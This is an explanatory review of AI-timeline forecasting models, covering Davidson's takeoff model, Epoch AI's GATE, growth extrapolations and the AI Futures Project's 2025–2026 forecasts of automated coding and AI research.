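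Davidson's milestone is AI that could "readily" automate all cognitive tasks, meaning that companies would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. The AI has to be good enough, and there have to be enough chips to run all the copies that would replace people. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. Davidson took Cotra's median requirement to be 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and raised it tenfold to a best guess of 10^36 FLOP, because automating all cognitive tasks is harder than transforming the economy.

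### One time step

The program repeats the same calculation at each time step. It starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, uses that to find the share of tasks AI can perform, and checks whether there are enough chips to run copies of the AI. There are nearly always enough chips. At Davidson's best guess, a world able to train such an AI could run about ten trillion copies of it.

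The automated tasks then add labour to research. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* introduces this with a simplified formula. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in software research, the yearly research input is

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. At f = 0 only people matter, and at f = 1 only compute does. In between, research input grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates. Davidson expects human input to grow by about 25% a year in the run-up to full automation and effective compute by about 100%. (These are continuous rates, so 100% means 2.7-fold a year.) With a quarter of the tasks automated, research input grows at 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 100%, or about 44% a year, and AI already contributes more of that growth than people do.

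The formula overstates the effect of automation because it leaves out some of the ways slow tasks hold up fast ones. The full model uses a production function that includes them. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Adding more AI workers raises output further, but to at most eight times its original level, because the human half becomes the bottleneck. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. For 20% of tasks the range is 1.25 to 2, and for 75% it is 4 to 64. The cube reflects Davidson's guess at how severe the bottlenecks are, for which he had only weakly relevant evidence. AI can also never replace the laboratory equipment that hardware research needs or the computers on which software researchers run experiments.

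More research then improves the technology. Davidson fitted growth models to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, data on image recognition suggested about 2.5 doublings of efficiency. He halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who expected slower progress on a problem nobody had solved before. Better software gets more out of every existing chip at once, while a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips.

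Automation also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three production functions of the same type, for software research, hardware research, and goods and services. Together they determine how much effective compute is available at the start of the next step, when the share of automated tasks is a little higher.

### Wake-up

Davidson also assumes that governments and companies "wake up" to AI's potential and invest more once it can readily automate 6% of tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so those tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year. When he wrote, the world spent less than $100 billion a year on chip research and perhaps $20 billion on AI software.

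At wake-up, annual growth in hardware research investment jumps from about 4% to 17%, and in software research investment from 20% to 25%. World spending on AI chips starts to double every three years. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run grows two- to threefold a year until it reaches a cap of about 10%. This last change matters most at first because it doesn't require new factories. Davidson thought it could increase the largest run's compute by one to three orders of magnitude.

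Davidson based the growth of chip spending on the revenue of TSMC and the wider chip industry, how long a chip factory takes to build, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. Munitions production grew 20–45% a year in most of the countries he examined. For hardware research he used past growth in research budgets, including those for American defence and space research after the war. For software research he assumed that strong demand would push growth a little above its recent rate. He called the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Astral Codex Ten said in 2023 that the model's wake-up date of about 2034 already looked much too late, and that a single wake-up moment was a modelling convenience. Epoch AI's GATE model instead derives investment from economic optimisation.

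### The effective FLOP gap

The feedback depends on how early AI becomes useful. Davidson expressed this as the effective FLOP gap, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks divided by the amount needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, so AI that can do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He considered one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

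The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude comes from indirect comparisons. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap would take two improvements of that size, which suggests five. Extrapolated scores on language benchmarks also put the easiest and hardest tests four or five orders of magnitude apart.

Comparisons between people suggest a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points, which would separate someone who could do few paid cognitive tasks from someone who could do nearly all of them. A network ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the implied gap is two orders of magnitude. Davidson also reasoned that companies might struggle to automate part of a job until AI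 could do almost all of it, which would narrow the gap further.

He then needed a threshold for every other share of tasks, and in his report he calls the method "pretty hacky". The model's code divides the gap, in orders of magnitude, into seven equal units. It sets the thresholds below the full requirement by 4 units for 50% of tasks, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, and 9.5 for 5%. It interpolates linearly between these points on a logarithmic scale. With a gap of 10^4, for example, the threshold for 35% lies halfway between the exponents for 20% and 50%, at about 7 × 10^32 FLOP. The thresholds for research tasks are somewhat lower than those for the wider economy, so AI may have taken over 40% of research by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

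### Threshold against feedback

Suppose, as a toy example, that six orders of magnitude are missing and developers gain one every two years. Without feedback, they need 12 years. If AI speeds up the last three, so that developers cover them 1.5, 2 and 4 times as fast, those three take 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 years. The first three still take six years, so the total is 8.8 years.

Most of the time saved comes from the modest early speedups. If developers covered the last order of magnitude instantly, they would save only another half a year. Davidson estimates that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take about a month. Speedups this fast matter a great deal for what happens after full automation, but they hardly affect the arrival date.

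The Full Takeoff Model allows the same comparison with realistic inputs. At Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy, and about five years if it does. Everything else is identical, so this feedback shortens the transition by about seven years.

Davidson also compared his model with Cotra's at three fixed requirements:

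| Requirement, 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's model | Full Takeoff Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 10^3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 10^4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 FLOP | 10^6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

Davidson's summary gives the last difference as eight years, which doesn't match its own dates. The table also understates the shift slightly, because Davidson's milestone is harder to reach.

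Over the whole range of requirements, the median moves from 2053 to 2043. Feedback accounts for only part of those ten years. Davidson attributed about six years to help from AI before full automation and two to faster growth in spending on training runs, while other features of his model push the date back. He said the two models used the same distribution of requirements, but he raised Cotra's requirements tenfold and cut the probability that developers would need more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

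When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, about as far as all his changes to Cotra's model had moved it.

### Why a wider gap can bring the date forward

In Davidson's model, a wider gap brings full automation sooner if the full requirement stays the same. AI that can do 20% of tasks is then easier to build, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help.

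If the three speedups in the toy example each cover two orders of magnitude instead of one, AI helps from the start, and the six orders of magnitude take 5.7 years instead of 8.8. If the speedups all fall within the last one and a half orders of magnitude, the total rises to 10.4 years. The accelerated period lasts 5.7 years in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so a slower takeoff goes with an earlier arrival. Davidson found a similar tradeoff in the full model, where shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three.

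The thresholds in the code follow the same pattern. With the requirement fixed at 10^36 FLOP, they work out as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Gap of 10^4 | Gap of 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10% | 10^31 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 20% | 10^32 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 FLOP | 4 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 100% | 10^36 FLOP | 10^36 FLOP |

With the wider gap, the compute needed for wake-up, when AI can automate 6% of tasks, falls from about 5 × 10^30 FLOP to about 10^28. The surge in investment and the help from AI therefore both come earlier.

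Part of this effect is an artefact of the interpolation. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP but still thinks 20% of tasks need 10^32, the gap between the two becomes a factor of 10^7, each of the seven units gets longer, and the thresholds below 20% fall. Wake-up then comes about 2.5 years earlier, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Davidson argues that if the harder tasks are bunched together in difficulty, the easier ones probably are too. That is reasonable as a rough guide, but it makes the date when the first tasks are automated depend partly on the forecaster's opinion about the hardest ones.

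The result also assumes that only the gap changes, but whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make partial automation less useful. If a forecaster widens the gap to 10^7, makes the research bottlenecks more severe and stops developers from making up for a smaller training run with more computation afterwards, the model gives a slower takeoff and a later date.

### Why 2043 and 2040 both circulate

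Epoch AI's website for the model has a "playground", where users can enter their own inputs, and a report on 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The 2043 figure is the median of those simulations. The 2040 figure comes from a single playground run with Davidson's best guess for every input.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the table in Davidson's summary also uses his best guesses and gives 2044. The remaining difference probably arises because developers can use more compute to run a model and less to train it. An AI model often does better if it can think for longer. OpenAI found, for example, that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Chips would be plentiful by the time developers approached full automation, so Davidson thought they might manage with a training run one to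 three orders of magnitude smaller. Including this trade-off moves his best-guess date from 2044 to 2039, close to the playground's 2040.

The 2043 median also seems to include the trade, since Davidson lists it among the reasons his median is earlier than Cotra's. The simulations probably give a later date than the playground because he redrew any combination of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, and a narrower gap delays arrival. Another version of the website, described in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 2045, but 2043 is the better figure to compare with other models' medians.

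### Criticism and replies

A reviewer of Davidson's draft made the most detailed technical criticism in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer objected most strongly to the evidence for the gap, arguing that AI had already passed the best humans in some fields and barely started in others, so its progress within one field, such as Go, is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. The reviewer also argued that several of Davidson's estimates were lower bounds, and that he should have relied on the largest of them instead of averaging.

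Davidson included a picture the reviewer recommended, Hans Moravec's landscape of human abilities with AI as a rising tide, but kept his best guess at four orders of magnitude. The reviewer's argument seems stronger. If it is right and the requirement for full automation stays the same, takeoff would be slower than Davidson estimated, but full automation would come sooner.

The reviewer also wanted Davidson to turn on the tradeoff between training compute and runtime compute, which was off in the draft. He did, with the five-year effect described above. A third objection was that better algorithms don't simply multiply compute. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over an older language model design grew with the size of the training run. Extending that trend from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP makes the transformer about 150 times more efficient than a fixed multiplier would suggest. Davidson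 acknowledges that some algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones, but his model still just multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency.

The model has no lag between developing AI and using it, which makes its dates too early. Davidson replied that he expected only short delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers. He also made his personal estimate of takeoff about 30% longer than the simulations gave. However, the reviewer thought that a new trick for getting models to reason might take AI "over the finish line" within a few years. Davidson put the chance of a large jump in progress around the human level at about 6%.

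The reviewer suggested checking the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions for the next ten years with what happened. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* partly checked the model in 2025 by comparing its growth rates with measured ones.

Astral Codex Ten raised a broader suspicion that forecasters adjust their many inputs until the answer matches the prevailing mood. Davidson's date of 2043 was later than Cotra's revised median of 2040, which she reached partly because his work persuaded her. Davidson took his compute requirement from Cotra's 2020 report, and adding feedback to the model couldn't correct that older estimate.

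## GATE and growth models, where investment sets the pace

Davidson had to guess how far investment would jump once people noticed what AI could do. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) calculates investment instead. In the model, an imaginary planner looks decades ahead and decides each year how much of the world's output to spend on AI. When the expected gains from automation are larger, the planner spends more and automation arrives sooner.

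In GATE, spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

### From spending to compute

In GATE, the world's effective compute is C = Q × S. Q is the FLOP that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which equals 1 at the start of 2025. Spending on chips raises Q, while spending on research raises both S and the FLOP per dollar of new hardware. As in Davidson's model, only the software gains apply to chips already in use.

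Research follows a semi-endogenous growth model. "Endogenous" means that technology improves because people in the model pay for research, not at a rate the modeller fixes in advance. "Semi" refers to ideas getting harder to find. A constant research budget produces slower and slower progress, so growth can continue only if the budget keeps rising. For software, *GATE* writes this as

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

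R is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant that makes the equation match current growth. The term with φ slows progress as S rises. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10% at first. Hardware follows the same kind of equation.

GATE starts with software efficiency growing 70% a year and hardware efficiency 27.5%. Both rates fall as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level. The starting software rate is lower than the one Epoch AI had measured for language models because it expected algorithms for automating every task to improve more slowly than algorithms for one benchmark.

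Chips cost more if the planner wants them quickly, because factories and supply chains take time to expand. With the default settings, adding u times the existing stock of compute in one year multiplies the normal price by

((2u + 1)^4 − 1) ÷ 8u

Expanding the stock by half in a year therefore costs 3.75 times the normal price, doubling it costs 10 times, and tripling it costs 39 times. About 30% of the stock also wears out each year. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgement. It uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumed that chip production would be much harder to speed up.

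### From compute to automated tasks

GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy, including physical ones, by the compute needed to automate them. AI can do 10% of them at the start. Doing all of them takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure that comes from the biological anchors method, as the AI Futures Project also notes. The share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, starting from about 10^30.6 FLOP. Going from 10% to 100% therefore takes roughly six orders of magnitude more compute, compared with about five in Davidson's model.

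The largest training run can be smaller than these figures suggest, because GATE, like Davidson's model, allows a trade between training compute and runtime compute. Running a model with 100 times as much compute makes up for a training run ten times smaller. The limit is a 100,000-fold increase, which replaces a factor of about 300 in training. With 2025 algorithms, the default settings imply these thresholds:

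| Share of tasks AI can do | Compute requirement | Training run needed with maximum runtime compute |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10% | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
| 30% | 8 × 10^31 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 50% | 2 × 10^33 FLOP | 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 100% | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the world's chips could supply about 10^28 effective FLOP a year for running AI. The planner can put nearly all of that into a single training run, which would be 200 times larger than the record and almost reach the first threshold in the table. Competing companies couldn't do this, because each has only some of the chips and needs many of them to serve customers.

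The planner uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". A worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest, which is somewhat more than Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain.

### How the planner chooses

Output depends on ordinary capital, K, and on total labour, T, which combines the work of people and digital workers on every task:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

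A stands for all other technology, and GATE keeps it constant. As in Davidson's model, slow tasks limit the gain from speeding up others. Even if unlimited digital workers do a share x of the tasks and people move to the rest, T can grow to at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)^2.5 times its original size. Automating half of all tasks could raise T almost sixfold. The exponent is within the range of 1 to 3 that Davidson used for research.

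Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It also divides compute between training and running AI. Its goal is to maximise the wellbeing of a typical household, added up over all future years:

Σ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is a discount rate of 5%, and g is population growth of 0.25%. With the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth a little over a third as much to someone who is twice as rich. The program starts with a guess for every year's choices, calculates the total, adjusts the choices to raise the total, and repeats. To simulate 80 years it plans 160 years ahead, so spending in 2025 depends on benefits expected decades later.

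Those benefits are enormous because digital workers could eventually do much of the work that people are paid roughly $50 trillion a year to do. The planner also knows from the start that AI will be able to do every task, so it doesn't wait for evidence of AI's potential before investing.

In *GATE*, research depends only on how much money the planner spends on it. AI speeds up research by making the world richer, which is a slower feedback than having AI do the research. The AI Futures Project describes *GATE* as splitting research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, which is true of Davidson's model but not of *GATE*.

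### The default run

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build GATE, describe its results with the default settings. The model's planner invests 24% of world output in AI in 2025, about $25 trillion, whereas major AI companies spent around $200 billion in 2024. (When Epoch AI released the model, *GATE* put the share of output at 20%.) In the model, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do 50–70% of them.

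These accounts relate growth to the share of automated tasks and give few calendar years. The simulation begins in 2025 with a 10% share. Growth of 23% in 2027 suggests that AI can do about 30% of tasks by then. The AI Futures Project's date of 2034 for the median settings presumably refers to full automation. If the largest training run grew steadily between those points, AI could do half of all tasks around 2029. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version for a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), and Benzell loosely put full automation at 2035 or 2040.

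A simple threshold calculation gives nearly the same date. The largest run has to grow from 5 × 10^25 to 10^34 FLOP, or 8.3 orders of magnitude. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, that takes about eight years, from the start of 2025 to 2033. GATE's planner spends over a hundred times as much as the companies did and still takes slightly longer, because most of the extra money goes to steep chip prices and GATE's algorithms improve only 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

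Potlogea and Ho called the growth forecast for 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible", and Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at about one in a thousand. The investment forecast for 2025 was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Potlogea and Ho suggested several reasons for the gap, including uncertainty, fear of regulation and flaws in the model, but still took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That reading is generous, because the model's planner collects all the benefits of automation and knows exactly how much compute it takes, and no real investor is in that position.

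### Adding frictions

GATE has three optional settings that make it less optimistic. Potlogea and Ho turned on all three and found that growth reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. They report the effects on growth and investment but not on dates, so the size of any delay has to be worked out from the equations.

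The "R&D wedge" accounts for companies' inability to capture all the benefits of the research they pay for. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, which makes each research dollar count as ten cents. Since λ is only 0.14, hardware and software efficiency would improve about 28% more slowly for the same spending. The wedge barely changed total investment in 2025.

Investor uncertainty has a larger effect on investment. In this version, the planner sees a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Together with the wedge, this lowers AI investment in 2025 from 24% of output to about 15%. But when the planner is expanding the stock of chips very quickly, the number it can add rises only with about the fourth root of spending, so this cut means roughly a tenth fewer new chips. The uncertainty also disappears once AI has automated more than 30% of tasks, so it mainly slows progress in the early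 years.

The labour setting assumes that people never change tasks. Workers displaced by AI cannot help with the remaining human tasks, so those tasks limit output more. Automating half of all tasks can then raise total labour at most 2.9-fold, instead of 5.8-fold. Full automation needs the same compute as before, but the world has less output to invest in reaching it. *GATE* predicts that this choice has modest effects on the path of growth.

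None of these frictions seems large enough to delay full automation by decades. The compute requirement matters more. When Benzell and Fradkin raised it to 10^41 FLOP, the highest value the website accepts, full automation moved into the second half of the century, but growth still reached 10% a year around 2030. When they narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, from 55% to 40% of the distance between the first training run and the full requirement, full automation came a little later and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. This matches Davidson's finding that a narrower gap delays arrival.

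### What reviewers criticised

An economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI recommended publishing it in an economics journal and particularly liked that it treats software and hardware gains differently. The reviewer mainly objected that GATE uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI work combine. An AI that begins by doing routine tasks for experienced workers may end up supervising or replacing them, and letting the number change over time might alter GATE's predictions. Benzell and Fradkin similarly complained that GATE needs one value for how easily any task can substitute for any other, even for tasks as different as trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

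The planner drew several criticisms. The reviewer for Epoch AI wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change the results, because they could greatly affect timelines in a model driven by investment. Benzell pointed out that rival companies duplicate one another's training runs, and suggested dividing training compute by five to account for the five leading companies. This would delay full automation by less than a year at the default run's average pace, because a factor of five is 0.7 orders of magnitude.

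Benzell and Fradkin also objected that GATE produces rapid growth within about a decade under every permitted setting. Its compute requirement covers physical work, but the model leaves out the cost of building the robots to do it. It also leaves out data, which might run short even if compute is plentiful.

The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE far too conservative. Even its optimistic 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median forecast, and he couldn't find settings that fixed this. He mainly objected that the model in effect leaves out superhuman AI, which could do research faster and better than people or change how quickly factories are built. Potlogea and Ho accept part of this, saying that a sudden acceleration from AI improving its own software can't happen in GATE unless the whole economy grows by something like 1,000% a year.

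The criticisms about robots, data and rival companies mostly concern how soon AI could do the easier tasks, while Greenblatt's objection matters most once AI is doing much of the research. GATE could therefore predict partial automation too early and still be too slow over the last few orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI warns that the model probably predicts poorly close to full automation and afterwards. In GATE, a larger training run is useful mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks people do today. Once AI can do all of them, the planner stops training, although a developer might well want AI that can do things no person can. The date of full automation is therefore among GATE's least reliable outputs. Epoch AI recommends using the model to study general patterns instead.

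Getting a stable answer from GATE can be difficult. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says the model has more than forty parameters and that its optional settings can make simulations especially unstable.

### Growth models without a compute requirement

Other growth models don't estimate how much compute AI needs. The best-known one that gives a date is David Roodman's 2020 extrapolation of world output, which uses estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Over that period, growth tended to speed up as the economy became larger. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power b, output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. An economy growing 3% a year, whose growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples (b = 0.5), would reach that point in about 67 years.

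In Roodman's fitted model, the median year of infinite output is about 2047. Real output can't become infinite, so the long-run growth pattern would have to break by then. The date is close to Cotra's 2050, but the model contains no AI, and growth in recent decades has been slower than that pattern predicts. A forecaster could treat 2047 as a weak reason not to dismiss very fast growth this century, but not as an estimate of when AI will be able to do any particular kind of work.

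The literature on explosive growth explains how AI might restart that acceleration. As Potlogea and Ho summarise it, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 argument is that companies can build more AI workers, whereas the human workforce grows slowly however much anyone invests. If more labour and capital also lead to more new ideas, doubling both can more than double output, and growth accelerates. GATE leaves out the effect of new ideas by keeping its general technology fixed, partly because unlimited growth is hard to handle in a model that maximises wellbeing over all future years. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument assumes AI that can replace workers, so it doesn't give a date when such AI will arrive.

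Models that simulate the transition usually take the date as an input. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports that growth rises to about 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's model when they assume full automation within 20 years. Jones, Sacher and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute (2026) also start from assumed paths of AI capability. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP then grows 15% a year. That is close to the 12% GATE gives when 40% of tasks are automated and all its frictions are included, though GATE also counts physical work. Unlike their model, GATE calculates when automation would reach that level.

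## The AI Futures Model and its moving dates, 2025 to 2026

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both took their compute requirement from Cotra's comparison with the brain. The AI Futures Project kept effective compute and feedback in the model it released in December 2025, but set the requirement by extending trends in what AI can already do. Its forecasters thought these trends had become better evidence than the brain comparison. New data on the trends also arrives every few months, and the forecasters revised their dates in April, August and November 2026, moving them earlier each time.

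The model simulates software research at the leading AI company. The company's chips and human workforce grow along projected paths, so AI speeds up progress only by finding better algorithms. In most simulations, most of the progress comes from software.

### Coding, taste and acceleration

At first, AI takes over a growing share of the company's coding. Researchers can then test ideas faster, but they still need compute to run the experiments, and each improvement in efficiency is harder to find than the last. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

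AI then has to acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. It is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, or if AI already has good taste when the stage begins. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that Lifland had raised his estimate of the value of good taste, and now assumed that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher.

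After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but useful ideas keep getting harder to find. With Lifland's December settings, each doubling of AI's research speedup would take about 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter, which led to runaway progress. The August version added the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes the fastest runaways less likely. As in Davidson's model, this final acceleration hardly affects the date of full automation.

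### How a time horizon becomes a compute requirement

In December, the forecasters set the requirement for an Automated Coder using METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters used a reliability of 80%. METR had extended the trend over calendar time, but the AI Futures Model ties the horizon to effective compute, so the trend speeds up when AI helps with research and slows down when the supply of chips grows more slowly.

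Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI has a horizon of four hours and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 500 times as long, or about nine doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, each doubling takes about a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute, and nine take about 3.1. An Automated Coder would then need roughly 1,200 times today's effective compute. Developers would reach that level in three years at the current rate, or sooner with help from AI. This calculation doesn't require knowing how much computation a brain performs or how many FLOP the best AI took to train.

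The forecast also depends on how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at four months per doubling. He settled on a three-year horizon, then cut it to one year in April, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

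The arrival date also depends on whether the doublings speed up. The forecasters expected each doubling to need less effective compute than the last, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In the example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, nine of them take about 25 months instead of 36, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With Kokotajlo's December settings, assuming steady doublings instead delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doublings every four months, the rate since companies began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, gave a date of 2030.

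METR may not be able to keep measuring time horizons for much longer. As tasks get longer, it has to pay skilled people for more hours to find out how long each task takes, and Kokotajlo feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring them by 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

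### Coding uplift and revenue

These problems led Lifland and colleagues to add two more ways of setting the requirement in August. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. In the simplest version this quantity doubles at a constant rate:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

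Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and would take about 21 months, until May 2028.

The arrival date depends much less on the required level here than it does with time horizons. The full model requires an uplift of 32, and using that figure in the simple rule delays the date by only about four months. Today's uplift is harder to pin down. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview,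 one of the models behind the rise, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate still, partly out of respect for researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

With the requirement fixed at 20, the simple rule gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
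| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

In the full model, today's uplift and its growth rate determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as effective compute rises. The program then calculates how much effective compute AI would need to do all the coding. As AI approaches that point, uplift grows faster than the simple rule implies, because the few tasks left to people slow down the rest.

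The other new method uses revenue. According to the forecasters, the leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. They extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect a company with an Automated Coder to earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Nobody knows what revenue would correspond to fully automated coding.

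With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. He found this reassuring because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods all use the same simulation of effective compute growth.

### The dates by author

At first, the model made the group's forecasts later. In April 2025 the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then quickly becomes superintelligent during 2027. With median settings, one of the models behind the scenario gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. The new model gave December 2031.

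About two of those five years came from weaker feedback. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and, partly because of a bug, overestimated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, the need for compute to run experiments added another, and revised estimates, mostly of time horizons, added the remaining year.

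The forecasts then moved the other way. The table gives median dates, apart from those for November, and includes each forecaster's personal adjustments:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | none | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | none | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
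| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely 2027 | likely 2027 | likely 2027 |

The December figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. They differ by a few months from those in the December post, which gave 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland.

The April change came mostly from faster growth in time horizons. METR had revised its measurements, and new models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The August change was smaller and came with new methods. The forecasters remained far apart, with Kokotajlo giving a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030 and Lifland giving the same chance by October 2070.

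In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own AI 2027 scenario. By July the figure was closer to 75%, which would put an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

The last row of the table understates the change in November because its milestone is harder. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes after an Automated Coder, and in August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved the most. In August he expected an Automated Coder in 2030, and three months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

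### METR's estimate

The biggest reason for the change was an investigation by METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

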